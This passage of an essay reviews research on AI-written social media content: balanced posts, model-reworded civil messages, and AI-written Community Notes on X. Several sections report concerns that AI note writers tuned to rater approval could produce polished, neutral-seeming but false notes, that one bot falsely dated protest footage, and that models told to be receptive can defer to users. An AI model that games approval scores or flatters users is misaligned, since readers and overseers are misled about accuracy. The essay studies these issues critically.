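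Still, for people who ask a chatbot a sceptical question, Cheon's results mostly support the optimists, and they fit Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots rarely endorse claims about vaccines and autism. But posts can come from a different kind of request. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested models with prompts that asked for a yes or a no. In most conditions, none of the answers were balanced, and in the best condition only 11% were. On matters of opinion, the models also tended to give only the arguments that suited their answer. The main exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where the models often gave a more balanced answer despite the instruction.

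Models told to answer yes or no unsurprisingly did so, which suggests that the form of a request can affect balance more than the state of the evidence does. The missing experiment is the reverse one, in which users ask for a balanced post about a settled question. A good model would write that the evidence isn't balanced, rather than just follow the request and produce something like the invented post about MMR.

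### An opposing view for every column

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* ran something close to that experiment on its opinion pages. Its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted the liberal section to reflect more points of view, and the newspaper introduced a button called Insights. According to the newspaper's *L.A. Times Insights*, the feature estimates a column's place on the political spectrum, summarises the column with annotations and adds different views from various sources. The editorial staff don't write any of this, and Futurism reports that the *Times* generated it with help from Perplexity, an AI search company.

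A day after the launch, reporters noticed what Insights had added to a column by Gustavo Arellano. The column was about Anaheim, a California city that had removed four Ku Klux Klan members from its council a century earlier, and it called the Klan's presence a stain on the city's history. According to The Decoder, Insights had added a note under the heading "Different Views on the Topic" that local historical accounts sometimes present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change rather than as an explicitly hate-driven movement. Another note cited critics who felt that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

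The newspaper took the notes down, and headlines unfairly accused its AI of defending the Klan. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* explains that many reports left out the sentence's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". With those words, the sentence reads more like a criticism of the local accounts than an endorsement of them. The managing editor, Hector Becerra, said the sentence hadn't defended the Klan but was so indirect that people misread it. Futurism also concedes that the claims weren't exactly wrong.

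The note's position on the page caused the trouble. The note may have been accurate, its wording was neutral, and it could have had a good citation. But Insights had a space for opposing views, and something had to go in it even when the column was about the Klan. An observation about how some people had played down the Klan became, under that heading, the other side of a debate about it. A human editor would probably have left the space empty.

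The feature did better on ordinary political disputes. Matt K. Lewis, a conservative columnist, told the Associated Press that he was pleasantly surprised and found the counterpoints "very fair", according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025). Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican, but Insights had labelled one of his columns "center-left", and he guessed that this was because he had criticised Donald Trump. If he is right, the label was based on whom he criticised rather than on his wider politics.

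Other counterpoints were fair but gave the reader very little information. One column opposed cuts to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency behind American weather forecasts. The counterpoint in Insights was that Trump's supporters see the cuts as part of a wider effort to shrink government and end programmes they consider nonessential. That is surely their view, but a useful reply would have named a programme the country could do without and explained why, which takes some knowledge of the agency.

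TheWrap reports that the *Times* was still using Insights on opinion pieces in April 2025. The newspaper hadn't answered the Associated Press's questions about how readers were responding, so it's unclear whether Insights left any of them better informed.

### How much of the balance is in the text

Almost all the value of neutral wording, like that of the absence of insults, is in the wording itself, and readers benefit from it in an opinion column or in a fact-checking note under a post. Neutral wording is little evidence of the quality of the argument, because a model can replace loaded terms without knowing anything about the dispute.

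Covering the opposing view is only part of balance, since a text may present a weak version of it. People who hold that view are well placed to judge whether the version is weak. Anthropic asks Claude in its guidelines to describe each side in terms that side would recognise and support, and the Habermas Machine's groups applied a similar check whenever they criticised a draft. A platform could do the same by showing the relevant paragraph to a few people who disagree with the post. This takes more work than detecting the word "although", but it doesn't require experts.

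Stating the other side is at best evidence that a post gives each side the right weight, and on settled questions it may even be evidence that the post doesn't. Suppose a platform has 100 posts about open questions and 100 about settled ones, and half of each are sound. On the open questions, 40 of the 50 sound posts and 10 of the 50 unsound ones respectfully state the other side. On the settled questions, only 5 of the 50 sound posts do, compared with 20 of the 50 unsound ones, because people who know that vaccines don't cause autism see less need to present the alternative.

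Of the 200 posts, 75 have the marker, and 45 of those (60%) are sound, compared with 50% of all posts. A researcher who tested the marker on the whole archive would therefore conclude that it works. But on the settled questions, where errors are easiest to establish, only 5 of the 25 posts with the marker are sound, so 80% of the posts the platform promoted on those questions would be wrong.

It could avoid this by rewarding the marker only on open questions. But then someone has to decide which questions are open, as OpenAI does when it limits its test to legitimate viewpoints, and that requires weighing the evidence.

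## Does civil wording produced by a model improve a discussion?

A platform can reward civil wording without deciding which questions are open, because civility on any subject includes leaving out insults. But people usually also want the participants in a civil discussion to listen to one another, change their minds when they hear a better argument, and keep taking part when they disagree. Wording alone can't provide any of this. Two neighbours can exchange ten courteous messages about a bus lane without either considering what the other wrote, while a third reads every objection and bluntly admits that she was wrong about the parking. Polite wording is therefore only a sign of good conduct. It may also encourage good conduct, because it's easier to listen to someone who isn't being rude, and researchers can test whether it does.

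### Textbook arguments

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) took 13,498 social and political posts from before language models were common, along with the most upvoted and least upvoted direct reply to each. They compared those replies with ones written to the same posts by three older models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model received the post and a line telling it that it had one chance to change the writer's view.

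Automatic classifiers then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on each of 27 features of argument quality. Some features, such as clarity, cogency and rhetorical effectiveness, come from research on argument. Others, such as respect, empathy, storytelling and engagement with other people's arguments, come from social scientists' work on deliberation.

| Feature | Difference in average score | Higher in |
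|---|---|---|
| References to other participants | 0.35 | Human replies |
| Impact | 0.31 | Model replies |
| Positive engagement with others' arguments | 0.28 | Model replies |
| Rhetorical effectiveness | 0.24 | Model replies |
| Explicit respect | 0.23 | Model replies |
| Implicit respect | 0.21 | Human replies |
| Cogency | 0.18 | Model replies |
| Negative emotion | 0.18 | Human replies |
| Requests for justification | 0.13 | Human replies |

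Dönmez and colleagues liken the model-written replies to textbook arguments because the replies were cogent, justified, openly respectful and positive in tone. People more often referred to other participants and asked for their reasons, which is closer to listening.

A reply can sound attentive without addressing what was said, as one pair of replies shows. The original post claimed that atheists in Western countries don't face real persecution. A model's reply began with "I understand where you're coming from" and went on to describe discrimination against atheists in "many parts of the world", which the post hadn't denied. The human reply skipped the courtesies and brought up American states that, according to its writer, bar atheists from public office. This addressed the post's claim, whether or not the writer had the law right. We can't infer from one pair how often models miss the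 point.

The scores are also open to doubt. In a discussion about automation, one person replied that Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week and that people now work longer than ever. The classifier gave this reply 0.23 for impact. It gave 0.99 to a reply from GPT-3.5 which argued that automation might create jobs in industries nobody can imagine yet. Dönmez and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are noisy and may not match human judgment. They used only one prompt and didn't test which replies people found more persuasive. ChangeMyView users can mark a comment that changed their view, but these marks were too rare and unevenly spread to use in the comparison.

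A simple statistical classifier could distinguish human replies from model replies about 98% of the time using only the 27 scores. A platform that ranked this forum's replies by explicit respect, cogency and impact would therefore probably favour the models' replies, whether or not they answered the post.

### Rewording what people wanted to say

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested polite wording in online chats between Americans who disagreed about gun laws. The chats took place in October 2022. In some of them, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested three alternatives to one person's message on every other turn, before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or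 keep the original, and the partner saw only the final version.

The experiment had 1,574 participants, and writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. The partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the same right to express and promote their views that one wants for oneself. In chats long enough for four suggestions, this gain was about 6 points.

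A partner who felt understood may not have been, because GPT-3 had written the restatement and the writer may have sent it without much thought. The writers' own answers are better evidence that something besides the wording changed. The writers didn't rate the conversation any higher, but their democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners', even though they knew that GPT-3 had written the polite phrases.

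The experiment provided no evidence that politer messages made anyone more willing to revise a view. Participants' views on gun policy changed no more in assisted chats than in the others. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because they wanted a tool that improves conversations without pushing people towards a position.

Politeness did not clearly keep people talking, either. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the planned length. When the researchers compared longer and shorter chats, they assumed that the suggestions did not affect how long people stayed, and they report several tests that support this. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect on how people felt about their opponents.

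More recently, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested polite wording in moral advice. The researchers used posts from another Reddit forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took replies with the verdict that the poster was in the wrong and had models make them more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the other person's perspective and hedging claims. In their main set of human replies, the rewritten version kept the verdict 97.9% of the time.

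They then showed 200 people some of the original replies beside the rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale for human replies, but by only 0.13 for model replies. Participants also thought the person who had asked for advice would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. This was only a prediction, because the experiment didn't include the people who had asked.

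Model replies gained little from rewriting, even though it changed their wording almost as much as it changed the wording of human replies. On the researchers' measure of receptiveness, scores rose by 2.70 standard deviations for human replies and 2.20 for model replies. The gains may have differed because many of the human replies were harsh to begin with, while the models' replies were already polite enough. If so, most of the benefit comes from removing rudeness, and extra courtesy adds little. A platform where nearly every comment is already polite would then gain almost nothing by ranking the most courteous ones first.

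### Giving people something to say

Argyle's assistant reworded messages that people had already written, but other tools write the whole message. The most familiar are smart replies, the short suggested answers that appear below an email or text message. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, discussed how the site should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to Google's smart replies, which made up 14% of all messages on average.

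People who choose smart replies may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used the random assignment of access to estimate the effect of using them. Partners rated people who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The estimates, which have a wide margin of error, imply that a person who sent only smart replies would score about 16 points higher on cooperation than one who sent none, on a scale that apparently runs from 7 to 49. At the average rate of 14%, the gain would be about 2 points.

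Suspected use had the opposite association. The more smart replies people thought their partner was using, the less cooperative they considered that partner and the less close they felt, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so someone who typed every word could still be suspected of using smart replies and judged less favourably. This part of the result is only a correlation, and a partner's unfriendliness may have caused the suspicion.

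In the first experiment, access to smart replies made a participant's messages slightly more positive, by 0.026 on a scale from -1 to 1, and the difference was not significant once the researchers excluded the smart replies themselves. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than conversations without any. Suggestions chosen for their negative tone made conversations more negative than Google's did, but again mainly because people sent them. The best sign that smart replies also affect what people type themselves comes from the first experiment, where people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages.

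Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, examined what readers conclude about a sender. In two studies with 399 participants in total, people read an imaginary message, for example from a friend after a neighbourhood event had gone badly. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. The label made thanks and apologies weaker evidence that the sender was warm, but it also made blame weaker evidence that the sender was cold. So the label reduced how much readers felt they could infer about the sender from the same words (their signal value), rather than simply making senders look worse. If readers begin to suspect AI everywhere, people who write their own apologies will probably lose some credit too.

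Tools that help people join a group discussion can have similar problems. In January 2025, Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 Americans into groups of five for ten-minute discussions about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income (*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, 2025). Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

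All four tools led people to write longer comments. With the chat assistant, for example, comments averaged about 29 words, compared with 19 in groups without AI. The conversation starter also made participation more even within groups, and comments written with its help had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply. But people in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starter found the comments less informative and of lower quality, and dislikes increased with all four tools.

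Participants also rated the replies to their own comments. These ratings were about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale in groups with the conversation starter, the tool that did most to spread participation, after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. The differences for the other tools were too small to distinguish from chance in that analysis.

These results aren't strong evidence against polite wording, because the tools weren't designed to add it. The instructions for the chat assistant and the ready-made replies told the model it could be direct and didn't have to be overly respectful. Like smart replies, most of the tools gave people something to say. The feedback tool, which commented on people's own drafts, was the closest to Argyle's assistant. It didn't significantly lower the perceived quality of comments, and participants felt they shared values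 with 43% of the others in their group, up from 34%.

In groups without an AI tool, participants thought that 14% of the others were using AI. That figure rose to between 38% and 44% in groups with one, depending on the tool. Many participants complained that other people's comments sounded robotic or generic.

In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on simulated social media. AI-written summaries improved the quality of users' comments but reduced their engagement with the threads. The comments also became more similar to the summaries, so some of the improvement may have come from users repeating well-written text.

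### Polite hostility and hidden anger

Polite wording can carry hostile or dishonest content. Suppose someone writes, "Keep those thieves from the estate out of our park." A model could turn this into, "I know how much we all value the park, and I wonder whether residents of the estate might prefer the one on Mill Road." The insult is gone, but the writer still wants to keep the same people out. In Isley's experiment, rewritten replies kept their verdict at a high rate. This is good when the verdict is fair, but a tool that reliably preserves what people mean will also preserve a hostile or false message.

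Optimists can reply that the demand was no better when it was rude. Politeness never guaranteed honesty, and the people on the estate have at least been spared an insult. They may also find it easier to argue against a proposal about parks than to answer someone who calls them thieves. This is a convincing defence of the individual comment, but it doesn't help a ranking system much. A classifier could use rudeness to find comments from people who wanted to keep others out. Those people will be rude less often when a model writes for them, so the classifier will more often have to judge the proposal itself.

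The other objection is that uniform politeness can hide real anger or disagreement. Dönmez and colleagues argue that negative emotion plays a vital role when people discuss charged subjects, and the model replies they studied contained less of it. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, the ready-made replies came in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions. Users picked the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%. Some may have been avoiding an argument, but we can't tell, because nobody compared their choices with their private views.

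Isley and colleagues show that a reply can be polite and still tell people they were in the wrong. However, they found that simply telling a model to be more receptive can also make it defer to the user's view. The model stayed independent when it first reached its own judgment. Argyle's assistant had a similar safeguard, because people wrote what they thought before they saw any suggestions and could reject them all.

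Anger is harder to preserve. A shop owner might write, "This bus lane will finish me, and none of you care." A model could change this to, "I have some concerns about how the bus lane may affect my business." She is still against the bus lane, but a reader can no longer tell her from someone who expects to lose a few customers, and checking whether her verdict had changed wouldn't reveal the difference. A good writing tool would instead help her say politely that she will have to close by Christmas. Even then, if Khadpe's results apply here, a reader who suspects a model wrote the message may doubt that she is as desperate as it sounds.

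## How did model-written fact-checks fare with raters who disagree politically?

Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers correct misleading posts. Some write short notes with sources, others rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, language models have also been able to submit notes, which X labels as AI-written. The same volunteers rate them under the same rules. Most of the questions the Habermas Machine's groups discussed were matters of opinion, but a note about a misleading post can be right or wrong.

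### How the bridging algorithm works

If X simply counted votes, the side with more raters could get its own notes displayed and block everyone else's. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for approval that the raters' political views can't explain. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as a formula that predicts each rating. In simpler notation, it is:

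*r* = *μ* + *u* + *h* + *fg*

Here *r* is one person's rating of one note, scored 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *u* is how much more generous this rater is than others. The rater's viewpoint is *f* and the note's slant is *g*, so their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note's helpfulness score, *h*, is what remains after accounting for the other terms.

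The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right. In practice, negative values of *f* mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

Suppose that *μ* is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and *f* is -1 for everyone on the left and 1 for everyone on the right. One note gets 80 ratings from the left, all helpful, and 20 from the right, all not helpful. The formula fits these ratings if *g* is -0.5 and *h* is 0.1. Another note gets a helpful rating from 70% of raters on each side and a not helpful rating from the rest, so its *g* is 0 and its *h* is 0.3. The second note scores higher, although only 70% of its raters found it helpful, compared with 80% for the first.

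X displays notes whose scores pass a threshold and rejects those with low scores. The rest need more ratings, and most notes stay in that category. The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and a separate filter holds back notes that divide raters along political lines.

### A field test with 1,614 notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe an AI note writer they ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that users had flagged as misleading. For each post, xAI's Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include outlets from the left, centre and right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% because there was too little evidence.

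For the remaining posts, GPT-5-mini wrote a note of under 280 characters. It was instructed to rely on the evidence Grok had found, which consisted of links and Grok's descriptions of them. Software then checked the note's length and whether the links worked, and a small model trained on earlier ratings screened out notes that sounded like opinion. Li and Bakker describe no later step that checked whether the linked pages supported the finished note.

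The writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers had written 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. The study uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, divided into three groups by inferred viewpoint.

| Raters | Model notes: average share of helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of helpful ratings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11 |
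| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 13 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 6 |

When Li and Bakker included only posts with both kinds of note, the differences were slightly smaller, at 9, 11 and 5 points. After they adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage of the model-written notes on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 among right-leaning raters. In their main statistical model, which treats viewpoint as continuous, the advantage reaches zero at about 0.55 on the right and about -1 on the left. This implies that raters further to the right preferred the human notes.

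The model's advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated both notes on a post. In 71% of these comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. Raters preferred the model's note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Many may have been judging mainly whether the post needed correcting, in which case the choice of note would make little difference. When Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's average was still higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

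Even a small advantage is a good result for the optimists. The volunteers who write notes care enough about misleading posts to correct them for free, so they are harder to outperform than typical social media users. The raters could also see when a model had written a note.

The model did best on health and medicine and on conspiracy theories, which have many authoritative sources to cite. It had no clear advantage on AI-generated images and videos. Volunteers sometimes found evidence when the model couldn't. Of the sports posts it skipped for lack of evidence, 94% later received a human note, as did 73% of the posts about AI-generated content.

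### What raters praised and criticised

Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. Those who rate a note helpful can choose tags that praise it, those who rate it unhelpful can choose critical tags, and those who rate it somewhat helpful can choose both. Li and Bakker compared how often raters chose each tag for model-written and human-written notes on the same posts.

| Tag | Share of | Model notes | Human notes |
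|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | Favourable ratings | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | Favourable ratings | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | Critical ratings | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | Critical ratings | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | Critical ratings | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Irrelevant sources | Critical ratings | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Incorrect | Critical ratings | 24.0% | 22.6% |
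| Note not needed | Critical ratings | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Critics of the model's notes complained less about tone and missing sources than critics of human notes did, but they complained about errors roughly as often. The small difference in how often they used the "incorrect" tag could easily be chance. We would expect roughly this pattern if models were better than people at the form of a fact-check but not its substance.

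But these are shares of critical ratings, and the model's notes received fewer of those. On posts with both kinds of note, about 21% of ratings for model notes and 29% for human notes were critical, if the three groups of raters count equally. By this rough calculation, raters called the note incorrect in 5% of all ratings for model notes and nearly 7% for human notes. They called it argumentative or biased in about 3% for model notes and 6.5% for human notes. Raters therefore saw the model's notes as more accurate and, by a larger margin, better in tone. But they can only report errors they notice, and someone who doesn't open the links may miss an unsupported claim.

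By the same calculation, complaints that a note was unnecessary made up between 7% and 8% of all ratings for both kinds of note. They were a larger share of the criticism of model notes because those notes drew fewer complaints of other kinds. Li and Bakker found that the AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally, which can produce a note that is true, neutral and well sourced but helps no one. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a similar failure in which an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

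The model also cited outlets with modestly higher independent ratings for factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the website Media Bias/Fact Check gave them an average of 3.48, compared with 3.21 for the outlets people cited. The ratings covered 58% of the model's links but only 38% of the human ones. Many of the unrated links led to social media. Volunteers linked to X posts in 19% of their notes and the model in 4%, while the model cited Reuters much more often. But an old X post may be the best evidence that a supposedly new video has been around for years. And as with Grokipedia, an outlet's rating doesn't show whether the cited page contains the claim.

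Human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but among model notes the number of links made almost no difference. This could be an early sign of decoupling, though it concerns ratings and not accuracy. A more ordinary explanation is that the model's instructions required at least one link, so only human notes could be rated lower for having none. In R Street Institute's count of all notes, every AI-written one had a link, while 12% of the human ones didn't.

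Easily measured features explain little of the model's advantage. When Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity, the advantage fell by only about 15%, from 0.104 to 0.088. Raters must have been responding to something else. That could have been better reasoning or more relevant evidence, or a neutral style that these measures don't capture.

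### Why the display rates seem to disagree

In Li and Bakker's study, X displayed 13.1% of the model-written notes and 18.0% of the human-written ones. R Street Institute counted all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, about 31,000 by 24 AI accounts and 392,000 by people. It found that X had displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones.

| Notes compared | Model notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
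|---|---|---|
| Field study, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Field study, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Field study, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| All notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All notes on X that X either displayed or rejected | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The human notes in the two studies are very different. R Street's count includes warnings about cryptocurrency scams and the 18% of notes whose writers thought the post wasn't misleading. In the field study, users had flagged every post and a model had judged it worth correcting. X displayed human notes on those posts at twice the rate it did across the platform. Li and Bakker's writer looks worse than people writing about the same posts, but even at 13.1% it had a higher display rate than about 85% of human writers across X, who choose their own posts.

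The model notes also started late, because X didn't offer a post to AI writers until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note got 51 ratings and the median model note got 22, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, or notes written within an hour of each other, the display rates were too close to tell apart. X rejected 1.1% of the model notes and 4.1% of the human ones. The field study suggests that models did about as well as people at getting notes displayed and somewhat better at avoiding rejection.

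R Street's AI figure covers 24 writers, and their results varied widely. Seven accounts had each written more than 2,000 notes, and most of their notes that received a verdict were successful. Two smaller accounts did worse than the average human writer.

The last row of the table shows what R Street Institute calls the verdict success rate, which is the share of notes X displayed out of all those it either displayed or rejected. It leaves out notes still waiting for ratings. R Street argues that this measures quality more fairly, because a good note can go unnoticed.

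That is a reasonable concern, but only about 20% of AI-written notes and 13% of human ones had received a verdict. The measure also leaves out notes that the filter held back because they divided raters politically, which are failures in a system meant to find agreement across political lines. The same formula gives 92% for the model notes in Li and Bakker's study and 81% for the human ones, although X displayed a smaller share of the model's notes than of the human ones. A writer can also improve its rate by deleting notes before raters reject them.

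R Street uses these rates to project that about 6,200 more AI-written notes would be shown if raters evaluated 7,040 that have had too little attention. This assumes that the neglected notes would do as well as the ones people chose to rate. R Street uses its findings to argue against European-style content moderation and state regulation of AI, so it has a policy position to defend, though the counts come from X's public data.

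### Notes written for the raters

AI soon wrote a large share of the programme's publicly visible notes. A Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of these notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the online publication Indicator.

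The largest AI writer belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their Community Writer wrote 52% of visible notes in June 2026 while using 22% of all ratings. It operates several accounts, so some of the eight that Indicator counted may have been X's own. People still covered posts that the models missed. Of the posts with a visible note, 30% had notes only from people and 42% only from AI writers.

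The Community Writer uses feedback from raters at nearly every stage. X trained one of its two writing models on notes that people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will approve a draft, and a third compares the draft with recent successes and failures. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. X's rules also strongly reward other AI writers for pleasing raters. Each writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number it rejects, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

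In strategic classification terms, the writers now know the scoring rule and can adapt to it. Li and colleagues, who include several members of X's team, warned about this before AI writers joined. If helpfulness and accuracy aren't perfectly correlated, they wrote, models that maximise helpfulness scores could learn to write polished, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong. Better models could also assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

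The Community Writer does have one check that goes beyond ratings. When a post contains an image or video, a model examines screenshots of the post and of the full pages linked in the note. If the note says a clip is old, for example, the linked page must show the same clip. Miller, Baxter and colleagues don't report how many errors this check catches or how often the notes that pass it are accurate.

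An earlier mistake by another bot shows why the check is useful. In October 2025 MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. A bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely saying the footage was from 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the bot eventually corrected itself.

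The Tow Center also found notes with easy-to-spot errors. One dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Raters kept that note from being displayed too, but its error was easier to catch than a wrong date for a video of a crowd in Boston, which few people could check from memory.

### When people correct the drafts

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts. Contributors rate a draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

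The final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes revised more times improved more. Grok adopted suggestions most often when they criticized sources (38%) or gave editorial advice (31%), and it adopted only 1% of those that expressed personal values.

The suggestions that Grok adopted most often weren't always the ones that raised scores. De and colleagues could compare scores before and after 285 revisions. Suggestions that challenged a claim were associated with a gain of 0.085, and editorial suggestions with a gain of 0.081. Criticism of sources had no clear effect, and suggestions with links or other checkable evidence did no better than the rest, but the sample is too small to conclude that better sources don't help. Raters seem to have liked improvements to a note's presentation about as much as challenges to its claims.

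X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. This gap doesn't show that human feedback made the notes worse, because collaborative notes received few ratings. The median one had only five raters across all its versions, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues say a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it. Each new version starts with no ratings, and most people who rated the first version didn't return for the second. Also, 76.5% of the posts had no other note, which may mean that few people saw them or that they were hard to check.

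### Helpful and accurate

The bridging algorithm protects well against notes that favor one side, because the other side will object, but less well against errors that favor neither. If a note gives the wrong year for a flood video, raters on the left and right may both find it plausible and rate it as helpful. Human notes drew more complaints about bias and opinion than the model's notes did, and those are the faults most likely to divide raters. A model that writes neutrally avoids those complaints whether or not its source supports the claim.

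Helpfulness and accuracy may still go together. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring on a divisive subject, but people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers, and without a model that could predict the notes' ratings. The result may not hold for notes from a system trained to please the raters.

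No one seems to have published an independent check of how accurate AI-written notes on X are. Li and Bakker, R Street and X's own team all measured ratings. *GitSearch* (2026) comes closer by having a model score the facts in an AI-written note against a human note that raters found helpful. But this measures agreement with the human note, so a correct AI note could lose points if the human note is wrong. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who thought AI writers could support their profession but not replace it. Their opinions of the system are informed, but the interviews didn't test the accuracy of its notes.

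A proper test of the notes' accuracy wouldn't be very expensive. X publishes the text and ratings of all notes, so professional fact-checkers could check 300 written by models and 300 written by people on the same posts, without knowing which were which. They would open every link and record whether the note was true and whether the source supported it. The R Street Institute assumes that checking a note takes about an hour and costs $55, so all 600 would cost roughly $33,000. If the sample included notes that X had displayed, rejected and left pending, the test would also show whether model-written notes with higher helpfulness scores are still more accurate.

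## Did good writing stop predicting good work once it became cheap?

Nobody has checked whether the AI-written notes that raters like best are also the most accurate. Researchers have come closer to such a test in science and freelance hiring, because they can compare a text with what happened later. They can see whether a journal published a paper, or whether a job applicant was hired and how the employer rated the work.

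The markers in these studies are complex prose and tailored job applications, not balance, civility or citations, so the results don't show how much value a citation has lost. But complex prose and tailored applications had also been useful markers, and language models made them much easier to produce.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, usually before a journal has accepted them. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields, 676,000 from SSRN, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology.

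To detect model use, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the wording of the originals and the rewrites. They classed a later paper as assisted if the wording of its abstract was closer to the rewrites than to the originals.

They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which in its usual form is:

*Reading ease* = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

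The invented sentence "We tested the drug on mice" scores about 102, while "We evaluated the pharmacological intervention in a murine model", which describes the same experiment, scores about −18. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so higher scores mean more complex writing. As a stand-in for quality, they recorded whether each preprint posted from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

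Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they had no detected assistance, but less likely if they were assisted. This reversal appeared in all three archives, and the writing in assisted papers was also more complex on average. The team found the same pattern when they looked at longer words, participial clauses or promotional language instead.

Editors usually don't know which authors used a model, so they see both kinds of paper together. The invented figures below show how this can affect how well good writing predicts good work.

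| | Complex papers published | Simple papers published |
|---|---|---|
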